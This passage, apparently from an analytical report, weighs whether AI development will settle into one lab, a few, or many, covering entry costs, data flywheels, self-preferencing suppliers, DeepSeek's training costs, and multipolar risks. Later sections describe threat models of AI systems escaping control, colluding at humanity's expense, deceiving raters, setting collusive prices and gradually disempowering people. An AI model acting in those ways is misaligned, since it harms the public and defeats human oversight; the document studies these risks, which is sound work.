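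In the free-entry example, three firms with equally good models can still earn a margin if entry is expensive. A lab therefore does not need to be ahead of the others, contrary to what Patel's objection implies. But if the frontier stops moving, newcomers can copy established methods on cheaper chips, and the cost of entry falls. When *F* falls from 4 to 1, the example has room for nine firms, and the margin falls from 2 to 1. Amodei's oligopoly therefore needs entry to stay expensive even after training budgets level off. It could if the labs have to retrain their models constantly, or if customers trust only suppliers with a long record. The main threat to the oligopoly is fast followers, which match the leader some months later at much lower cost.

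Amodei raised another difficulty himself. If AI systems learn to build AI systems, the skill that keeps newcomers out could spread through the whole economy. He thinks this would remove the advantages of companies in every industry, but only well after AI had reached the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also runs one of the few companies that would share his predicted market, so he has an interest in persuading investors that it will be profitable. His arithmetic shows how an oligopoly could support itself, but he gets the figure of three or four firms from the comparison with cloud computing.

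### Whether users' data could leave only one firm

A few large firms might not stay equal if having more customers makes a firm's AI model better. In a data flywheel, users produce corrections, ratings and examples, the developer trains on them, and the improved model attracts more use. In the economic model of this process in Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the market can tip from several firms to one even if no firm sets unfair prices or blocks entry.

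The simulation starts with four equal labs. Customers prefer more capable models but don't all choose the same one. If prices are equal and one lab's model is 10 per cent more capable than the other three, that lab's share rises from 25 to about 30 per cent under the assumed preferences. The extra use gives the lab more data, which it combines with computing power to improve its model. Old data loses value as people start to ask for different things.

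The outcome depends on how fast a lab turns use into valuable training data relative to how fast that data goes out of date. Zhang and Zhang report a threshold at a ratio of about 1.5. Below it, a lab that starts with 10 per cent more data than its rivals gradually loses the advantage, and the four firms end up with similar shares. Above it, the advantage grows until one firm has almost the whole market. They suggest making leading labs share feedback data, since breaking up the winner would not help if the same feedback loop then produced another one.

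The threshold is less precise than it looks. Zhang and Zhang did not measure the ratio for any real company, and they chose a baseline of 1.2 to keep it below the threshold. They also treat a central part of the model inconsistently. In their formula for how fast a model loses value, a lab that falls behind loses value faster, which widens the gap between firms, but in their calculation of the threshold the same effect closes the gap. Another coefficient, for the pressure from advancing technology, is about 2.8 in one passage and 1.5 in another. The model shows how a flywheel could tip the market, but its threshold of 1.5 can't be used to predict when that would happen.

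Other evidence makes a strong flywheel less likely. Korinek and Vipra think user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if each additional batch is worth much less than the last. Zhang and Zhang expect synthetic data, which AI systems generate, to strengthen the flywheel. But synthetic data could just as well help newcomers catch up, because a lab with plenty of chips and few customers can also produce it.

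### When suppliers compete with their own customers

Concentration in one part of the industry can spread to another. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) attribute concentration within and across the industry's layers to the structure of the technology. In a shorter account for the LPE Project, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman treats applications as a separate layer above chips, cloud computing and models. Google is active in all four layers, which gives it an advantage that a concentration index for each layer alone does not measure.

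Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, can benefit customers. Suppose that customers buy one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price, nobody buys at $10, and production costs nothing. A company that makes both the chips and the model charges $5 and sells five units. If one company makes the chips and another makes the model, the chipmaker charges the lab $5 per unit, the lab adds its own margin and charges $7.50, and customers buy only 2.5 units. The two companies together earn $18.75, less than the $25 the integrated company earns.

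An integrated company can use its control of computing power, data and access to customers against its rivals. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, so Microsoft could have used OpenAI's dependence against it. Companies with large websites can train on their own data while refusing it to other labs. A company that puts its model into an office program or an email service reaches customers whom an independent lab would have to win one at a time.

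In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) modelled a lab that sells access to its AI model while competing with its customers. Anthropic, for example, sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, and supplies the models behind competing tools such as Cursor. Such a supplier can harm a rival without raising its price, by giving the rival slower answers, tighter limits on document length or fewer features. Outsiders will struggle to prove that it did so on purpose.

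In the model, the supplier gains when poor service drives a rival's customers to its own application. It loses access fees when the rival shuts down or moves to another supplier. Besanson finds that it will favour its own application if

*α m s₀ (1 − s₀ + s) > p ρ η / q*

Here *α* is how much the application's quality depends on the AI model, *m* is the supplier's margin on its own application, *s₀* is that application's market share, and *s* is the market share of each rival. On the other side, *p* is the access fee, *ρ* is the chance that a rival is active, *η* is how strongly this chance responds to the quality of service, and *q* is the quality the rival receives.

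If a supplier's application has 30 per cent of the market and each rival has 5 per cent, with *α* = 0.75, *m* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5, the left side is about 0.084. With Besanson's baseline values of 0.15 for *p* and 0.5 for both *ρ* and *η*, the right side is 0.075, so the supplier gives its rivals worse service. If rivals can leave more easily and *η* rises to 0.8, the right side becomes 0.12 and the supplier has no reason to discriminate.

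A supplier may also treat all its customers well while they build products around its model, then reduce the quality of its service once switching has become expensive. Companies that foresee this may never build the products. Those that stay have less reason to improve their own software, because the supplier's poor service will limit how well it works.

A supplier can also withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all paying customers but limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at finding security flaws, to about a dozen partners. Besanson points out that the advantage from withholding a model lasts as long as the supplier chooses, whereas competitors can match faster service. He accepts that withholding a dangerous model can be good for society, but a customer without access cannot easily tell whether the supplier's motive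 is safety or profit.

Besanson estimated the incentive several companies have to give their own applications better service than those of rivals. On a scale of service quality from 0 to 1, he expected a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's figure is low because it earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses and from selling access to its models. Besanson thought the risk was higher in programming tools, but found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic had favoured its own tools. Many of the inputs are his own judgements, so the figures rank the companies' incentives rather than measure their behaviour.

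His most important assumption is that there is only one supplier of AI models. Other suppliers appear only as a reason why rivals might leave. He defends this assumption for customers who have built a product around one model and would find it hard to switch. It is weaker elsewhere, because software that sends each request to the most suitable model makes switching easier. Microsoft added Claude to its Copilot office assistant in March 2026, although it had long relied on OpenAI's models and could have kept favouring them.

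## The view that many developers and systems can coexist

Some researchers and investors expect more developers to coexist than the three or four firms Amodei predicts. They argue that labs may specialise in different kinds of work, that labs that fall behind may be able to catch up cheaply, and that rivals may hold one another in check so that none can dominate. The first two arguments are about markets and the third is about power, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

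### Specialisation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then started his own lab, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that whenever one company has made an advance in AI, others have scrambled to produce something similar and pushed prices down. He expects the same to happen with far more capable systems, and companies then to focus on different kinds of work, because "competition loves specialization". One company's AI might be the best at litigation and another's at some complicated branch of business.

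The argument depends on Sutskever's view of superintelligence, which he compares to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each trade by practising it. Mastering a field this way would take a lot of computing and experience, and a rival would need just as much to match it. Suppose that mastering litigation costs $10 billion, and that the business earns $12 billion for a sole supplier or $4 billion for each of two. The second company would lose $6 billion by entering, so it would do better to learn a field that nobody has taken. Many developers would survive, but a law firm might still find only one good supplier.

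Patel objected that the first company to build such a learner could put a copy of it into every job in the economy. The copies might be able to merge what they had learned, which people cannot do, so one company could fill all the niches before anyone else arrived. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his "strong intuition" was that things would go differently.

The objection matters more if the first company has a long lead. If there are 50 fields that each cost $2 billion to learn, a company that can spend $20 billion a year could take five of them with a six-month lead and all of them with a five-year lead. Profits from the first fields would shorten the time needed to take the rest by paying for faster learning, and so would any skill that carries over from one field to the next. Companies would therefore specialise only if several of them had similar learners at about the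 same time. Sutskever thinks this is the most likely outcome, but he did not derive it from specialisation.

However, when asked what a million copies of himself could achieve in research, he said the returns would diminish because research benefits from people who think differently. That would limit a company that tried to do all its AI research with copies of one mind. The lack of variety would matter less in litigation, where clients would be happy with a thousand equally good lawyers.

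Today's models are a poor test of the idea. Sutskever says they resemble one another because labs pre-train them on much the same text, and that they differ because each lab chooses its own problems for later training. So far this has produced general-purpose models with different strengths, sold to the same customers. The learner he describes does not exist yet, and he thinks it is 5 to 20 years away. He also has a stake in the answer, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), from investors who need a late entrant to be able to find a place in the market.

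### Catching up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, make the most detailed economic case for coexistence in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, written largely as a reply to Narechania and Sitaraman. They accept that only a few labs can afford to build the world's best model, but argue that fast followers can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost. The leader can then charge a high price only for what the followers' models cannot yet do.

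Supporters of this view begin with the relation between computing and performance. A model's error in predicting text is proportional to *C^(−α)*, where *C* is the amount of computing used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that *α* was about 0.05. At that value, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing has only about 12 per cent more error, while halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. A follower can therefore spend much less than the leader and fall only slightly behind.

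However, customers pay for finished work, where a small difference in error rate can matter a great deal. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will do so only 13 per cent of the time. A follower that is close to the leader on the power law can therefore be far behind it in the work that customers most want to hand over.

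Goldstein and Salib also rely on an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. They compare this to railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a second company could have built a competing line a few years later for very little.

At that rate, though, waiting six months saves only about 40 per cent, and getting the cost down to a twentieth would take almost three years. Goldstein and Salib also cite research estimating that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. A follower that stays eight months behind would pay half of what the leader paid for the same model, but its costs would double just as fast. If the leader's training run costs $1 billion today, the follower pays $500 million to match it eight months later. For the training run the leader does two years from now, those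 figures rise to $8 billion and $4 billion. The railway comparison doesn't account for this, because a second railway only has to match a line that already exists, whereas AI labs keep training larger models.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, believes that expensive pre-training no longer protects the leading labs at all, even though he puts the cost of training at $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two years later. His best evidence is GPT-5. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5 but got a better model by doing more work in the later stages of training. A lab may not need ever-larger pre-training runs, but the later stages also cost money, and so does finding out what works in them.

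### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Goldstein and Salib's main example of a fast follower is the Chinese lab DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and, by Goldstein and Salib's own figures, cost about a twentieth as much, though they say it came a year later at a tenth of the cost.

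DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Some people suspected that the lab had understated the hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, so DeepSeek's claim is plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run the final training.

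But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much such work costs at three other labs. Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries.

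These shares also give some evidence of how much a follower can save by copying. A lab that knows what worked for the leader should need fewer experiments, so final training should take up more of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu warn that estimates for three labs, with wide margins of error, cannot settle the question. Even so, both followers still spent most of their research computing on something other than the models they released.

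Goldstein and Salib reply in a footnote that OpenAI's published training cost also leaves out research, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. The first point is fair if the comparison is between the two labs. The second is less useful, because DeepSeek already gives V3 away. A new competitor has to match next year's models, which requires new research and chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China was a problem for his company and that money was not.

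### Whether followers can pay their way

The AI market may be large enough for several firms to afford training frontier models. Goldstein and Salib suppose that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train and that OpenAI spends about $5 billion a year serving its users, compared with more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On these numbers, the cost of training is small relative to revenue.

But the $1 billion covers only the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and using that figure instead brings the total to $10 billion before salaries. Anthropic expected to spend $9.7 billion in 2025 against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in growth. They may be right, but a new competitor would have to make the same investment.

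High revenue also does not disprove a natural monopoly in the strict sense, which depends only on total cost. Goldstein and Salib point out that when a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may build the next one just as cheaply. The comparison does not fit a lab well, because a lab can add data centres without training a second model. Their figures better support the more modest claim that the market can pay for more than one duplicate training run.

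Goldstein and Salib have a stronger case against the data flywheel. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers supply the problems by building virtual environments in which a computer can check the results. User data, they write, is "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to this process. They add that too much of it can do harm, and cite the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had trained into flattering its users.

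They allow that user data might matter again if AI systems have to learn physical trades. An AI might learn an electrician's job by watching a video feed and directing a person's hands. Sutskever's learner would make user data an advantage in many more kinds of work, since it would improve by doing its customers' work. Two of the arguments for coexistence therefore conflict. Specialisation protects a lab if what its AI learns on the job is valuable and hard to copy, while fast following works best if that knowledge is easy to copy or of little value.

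Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing can compete with them. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such a lab could try to compete through better ideas, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

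Copying methods is more promising. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. And a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept making progress.

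The biggest saving probably comes from distillation, training one model on another's answers. Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 93.9 per cent on the mathematics but only 59.1 per cent on the science. A follower that distils can therefore look closer to the leader on a narrow test than it is across all the work customers might want. It must still build its own environments for reinforcement learning, and the leader can prevent further distillation by keeping its best model in-house.

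Epoch AI concludes that copying can shrink a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but probably cannot eliminate it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is patchy, and a breakthrough could change the answer. Followers may also be content to sell a slightly worse model at a much lower price, which is enough for coexistence even if they never reach the frontier.

Smaller labs still need outside funding. Osawa's *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal Their Losses* describes the hardship of labs like MiniMax and Zhipu, which have no older, profitable business to support them. Within months of selling shares in Hong Kong, MiniMax began preparing to sell more in mainland China. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) attributes the two companies' interest in the stock market partly to the rising cost of competing.

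OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though, as Goldstein and Salib note, Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself, so their success is better evidence that investors will fund challengers than that challengers need little money.

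If catching up with the leading AI developers is as easy as Goldstein and Salib believe, it is less clear who will pay to develop the most advanced models. They describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but keep only about 1 per cent of it, because competition holds prices close to the cost of running the models. At the growth rate they cite, a single training run would cost more than the remaining $100 billion long before 2045. Elsewhere they argue that a few months of high profits after each advance would reward the leaders for their research. This depends on followers catching up soon enough to prevent a lasting monopoly, but only after the leaders have earned those profits.

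Some company heads also predict that many firms will prosper. In May 2025 a podcast host asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, about OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. "I think all of us are going to do well in this scenario," he replied, adding that some of the biggest winners might be companies that nobody had founded yet (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner*). His prediction may be right, but it adds little to the evidence, because he had an interest in making it. Alphabet was planning to spend $75 billion that year, mostly on servers and data centres, and its shareholders wanted to hear that the money was safe. An American court had also ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, which gave Pichai another reason to describe the next market as wide open.

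### A balance of power

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, the technology investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that the forecasts of a rapid take-off had been wrong. *David Sacks is correct*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his argument. He reasoned that if one lab's AI had been improving itself, that lab would have left the others behind. Instead, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He quoted another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than a single dominant AI.

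Sacks's main fear, and the bad outcome he thought most likely, was that a company and the state would ally to censor and control people. He thought such an alliance would be harder to form if there were several strong companies. He also expected open-weight models to offer 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, so customers would not depend on any one lab.

A close race in 2025 is weak evidence against a single winner, because people who predict a single winner also expect the race to be close at first. In *AI 2027*, the leader is only a few months ahead until its AI takes over much of the research. No lab had reached that point when Sacks wrote. He accepted that the situation could change and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

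Labs with similar models may also have very different amounts of power, because a lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Weaker labs can still balance a stronger one if they act together. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each. The leader could defeat any one of them, but together they have 60, so they have good reason to join forces. If all four grow at the same rate, the coalition stays ahead. If the leader grows by 50 per cent a year and the others by 20 per cent, the leader overtakes all three combined in less than two years. A coalition can therefore restrain a leader only if self-improving AI grows slowly enough for the rivals to notice the danger, agree on a response and act.

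The balance also depends on weapons. If defending computers is at least as easy as attacking them, a majority of well-behaved AI systems could contain one that had escaped its makers' control. But having more labs would offer little protection if one attack could disable every other lab's data centres.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described another way that many AI systems could coexist. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would help to develop new ones, so AI research could speed up greatly without any one system rewriting itself. People would decide what to build, and could use one service to check the work of another.

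Drexler's model is a good argument against the idea that automated research must produce one all-powerful mind, but it leaves open who would own the services. If one company ran them all, its managers could hold as much power as a single superintelligence would have given them. The industry has also moved towards general-purpose models that do long tasks on their own, and many customers would rather hand over a whole job than split it between separate tools. A developer can still limit such a model to one task, a fixed budget and few permissions, much as Drexler proposed, but a developer that does so will lose some customers to rivals that allow more.

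### What follows for a lab that falls behind

If many developers can coexist, a lab that falls a few months behind loses market share but can win it back with a later model. For example, a lab with revenue of $10 billion a quarter might delay a release by three months for safety testing. If it lost 20 per cent of its revenue during the delay and 5 per cent over the following year, the delay would cost $4 billion. The board can weigh that loss against the harm an unsafe model might do. If the first lab to finish took the whole market, the same delay could put the company out of business.

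If many developers and systems can coexist, no single lab has to outcompete all the others. A careless rival that came first would not get to decide everyone's future, so a careful lab would lose its main reason to believe it has a duty to win. It could keep improving its own systems, share its safety methods and help contain a rival's mistakes. Governments would also have less reason to merge their labs into one national project for fear of coming second.

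Developers would also get more than one chance to make AI safe. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them, found the faults and corrected them. AI developers could learn in the same way if the first powerful system did not take control and its failures were small enough for people to survive.

Delay would still be expensive for some labs, and it could be more so if followers can copy new models cheaply. Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until followers catch up in six months. If the lab releases it on time, it makes $2 billion. If it waits three months while a rival releases a similar model on schedule, followers can copy the rival's model and catch up just as soon, so the lab gets only three months of earnings and loses $1 billion. A lab with small reserves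 might not survive many such delays, even in an industry with room for plenty of others, because it still has to beat enough competitors to stay in business.

Coexistence would not make any particular model safe, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its market share. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to competition between general-purpose models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, which they consider more concentrated. They support regulation to deal with weapons and AI systems that people cannot control. Their figures provide one possible reason for it. If the cost of reaching a dangerous capability halves every eight months, a lab that withholds its model protects the public only until someone less careful can afford to build another.

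## The view that coexistence brings its own dangers

Some researchers agree that many developers and AI systems could exist side by side but argue that this would be unsafe. They worry about multipolar failure, in which people lose control of the future, or die out, because of what many AI systems and their owners do, even though none of them dominates the rest and perhaps none intends the result. This could happen if competition favours AI systems and companies that drop restraints that put them at a disadvantage, if governments and markets stop depending on people, or if one careless developer among many causes a disaster.

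### How competition could select against restraint

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. AI systems meet all three, because developers build different models, reuse the designs and data that worked, and drop the models that customers don't want.

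In Hendrycks's example, companies give their AI agents tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, and tell them not to break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent has every option the stricter agents have, plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, gives a less obvious example, an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder for people to understand.

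A small advantage is enough for less restrained agents to become the majority. If they start at 5 per cent of the agents in use and multiply 20 per cent faster than the others with each new version, they pass half after 17 versions. If more developers are careful and the share starts at 1 per cent, it takes 26 versions. This is why Hendrycks thinks having some responsible developers will not be enough.

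The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the general rule. If *z* measures how restrained a system is and *w* how many copies it leaves, and if the copies are faithful, average restraint changes in each generation by

*Cov(w, z) / w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance is negative if restrained systems leave fewer copies, and restraint then declines. But if fines are heavy, or customers avoid agents that might get them into trouble, it is positive and restraint spreads. The three conditions guarantee that selection will happen, but not that it will favour selfish systems.

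Hendrycks takes his evidence from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess two decades later, was far stronger and could learn other games, but nobody could read its reasons for a move. Developers gave up transparency for performance. This doesn't show that customers would accept an AI that deceives them, since they would be the victims. However, they can reject only the deception they notice, and a model that learns from people's ratings is rewarded for answers that seem right, even when they are wrong.

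Hendrycks also gives an example of regulation improving safety even though airlines and aircraft makers compete. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years because a government agency has to approve each design. Regulators can therefore change which traits succeed under competition. He adds that these rules are "written in blood", meaning that many followed fatal crashes.

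Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to whole companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells the story of a "production web". The story begins with a software tool that studies a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. The tool works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, too fast for human-run banks and regulators to follow. In one version, countries that regulate these companies strictly lose business to countries that don't. People get cheap goods for years, so nobody can prove any harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and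 oxygen gradually run out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He compares this process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, making one AI system or company safe would not stop the process. Critch still thinks doing so is worthwhile, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

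One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate and trade as fast as any other. The AI would protect the shareholders' interests, including their need for oxygen, and if this didn't slow the company's growth, competition wouldn't eliminate it. This is a good reply to the idea that automation must end in disaster, but it works less well when the harm falls on everyone, because a company that stops polluting pays the whole cost while its shareholders get only a small part of the benefit. Governments normally solve such problems with laws, and Critch's story ends badly partly because governments can't keep up.

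### How people could gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on people's work. Companies try to please people who have money, which most people have because companies need their labour. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of economic output as wages for more than a century.

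Competition could break this link. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments that resist this pressure to lose out. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. People might therefore have little reason to object while they still had the power to.

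If most of a government's revenue came from AI companies, it could ignore its citizens more easily, as states that live on oil revenue can, because it wouldn't depend much on their taxes. If repression makes workers produce a quarter less, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 20 per cent of its revenue, while one that gets only 8 per cent from those taxes loses 2 per cent. A government also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not.

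The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would escape poverty but depend on a government that no longer needed them. If it regulated AI-generated media to protect the public from manipulation, it would gain more control over what citizens read. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. The possible harms they describe range from people losing influence even as they grow richer to a more severe outcome in which people might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably.

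*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as an unintentional risk that arises from many AI systems rather than from any single system or event. A developer could therefore test each model before release and find nothing wrong. Managing the risk would mostly mean controlling how society uses AI after release and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

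Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People may respond to what they expect from AI before it happens, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Workers who think they will lose their jobs could organise against automation while employers still need them. Some countries might restrict AI and others might not, and the trend could stop or reverse.

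Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't notice and resist because companies would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Neither side has evidence of whether this influence would be stronger than public resistance. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since he thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict.

### When one careless developer is enough

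Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them will make a terrible mistake. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. With *p* at 2 per cent, this is 8 per cent for four developers and 33 per cent for twenty.

Careful developers can do little to reduce the risk from careless ones. If nineteen labs each have a 1 per cent risk and the twentieth has a 20 per cent risk, the combined risk is about 34 per cent. Even if the nineteen eliminated their own risk, 20 per cent would remain. The nineteen might train their models to refuse to help with dangerous viruses and keep the parameters private. But if the twentieth published the parameters of a similar model without testing it, anyone could copy it, and there would be no way to recall the copies.

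When several labs could each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic lab in effect decides for all of them, even if none is reckless. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this kind of problem as the unilateralist's curse. If ten labs independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

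These calculations assume that the labs fail independently. If all twenty models had the same flaws, the chance of at least one disaster would drop from 33 to 2 per cent, but the models would all fail together, leaving none to help. Independent failures are therefore worse if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but better if the remaining systems can contain a failure.

### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

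Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AI systems could band together against any system that tried to dominate, as groups of people have done against would-be tyrants. He calls such an alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and thinks it may be the best defence against selfish AI. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined. Even with power equally distributed, it would work only if the systems failed independently and had different goals, and if defence were at least as strong as attack.

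The number of AI systems in use is a poor guide to how many can fail independently. If a few companies run millions of copies of about ten AI minds, as Kokotajlo expects without international coordination, only about ten systems could fail independently. Copies of one model share its hidden flaws, so one copy is a poor check on another. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that early coordination and regulation might instead spread AI development across millions of small owners, but that this won't happen by default because huge data centres and training runs have large advantages.

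*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using thousands of specialised models, with separate "judge" models to assess their accuracy, legality and ethics. It cites a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. With five judges, the figure rises to 99 per cent. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a blind spot that all the judges share, the majority of three is right only 94 per cent of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 95 per cent.

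Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has three wrong answers and models choose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results suggest that buying models from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, although wrong answers on a test are not attempts to escape human control.

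Kulveit and colleagues describe how a flaw in behaviour can also spread between companies. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became available as training data for other models. A few lines of prompting could later make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave much the same way. The harm was small, but companies that train on the same internet can pick up each other's problems without copying any code, and distillation is a more direct way for this to happen.

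Competition may reduce variety further. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Hendrycks uses this as an example of successful designs spreading, and it also shows how two rivals can end up with the same faults.

Even AI systems with different aims might not check one another. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems have different goals but make a deal at humanity's expense. People would need to offer a system more for exposing such a plot than it could gain by joining, and Hendrycks doubts that people would have much to offer an advanced AI. He compares the relationship they would need to the one between corals and the algae that live inside them, which give the coral as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they produce in return for shelter and chemicals. Such an arrangement might not last if AI systems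 could do better without people.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can collude without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Rivalry between owners therefore doesn't guarantee that their AI systems will compete. The agents were pursuing the profits they had been told to seek, so the study isn't evidence that they would turn against their owners.

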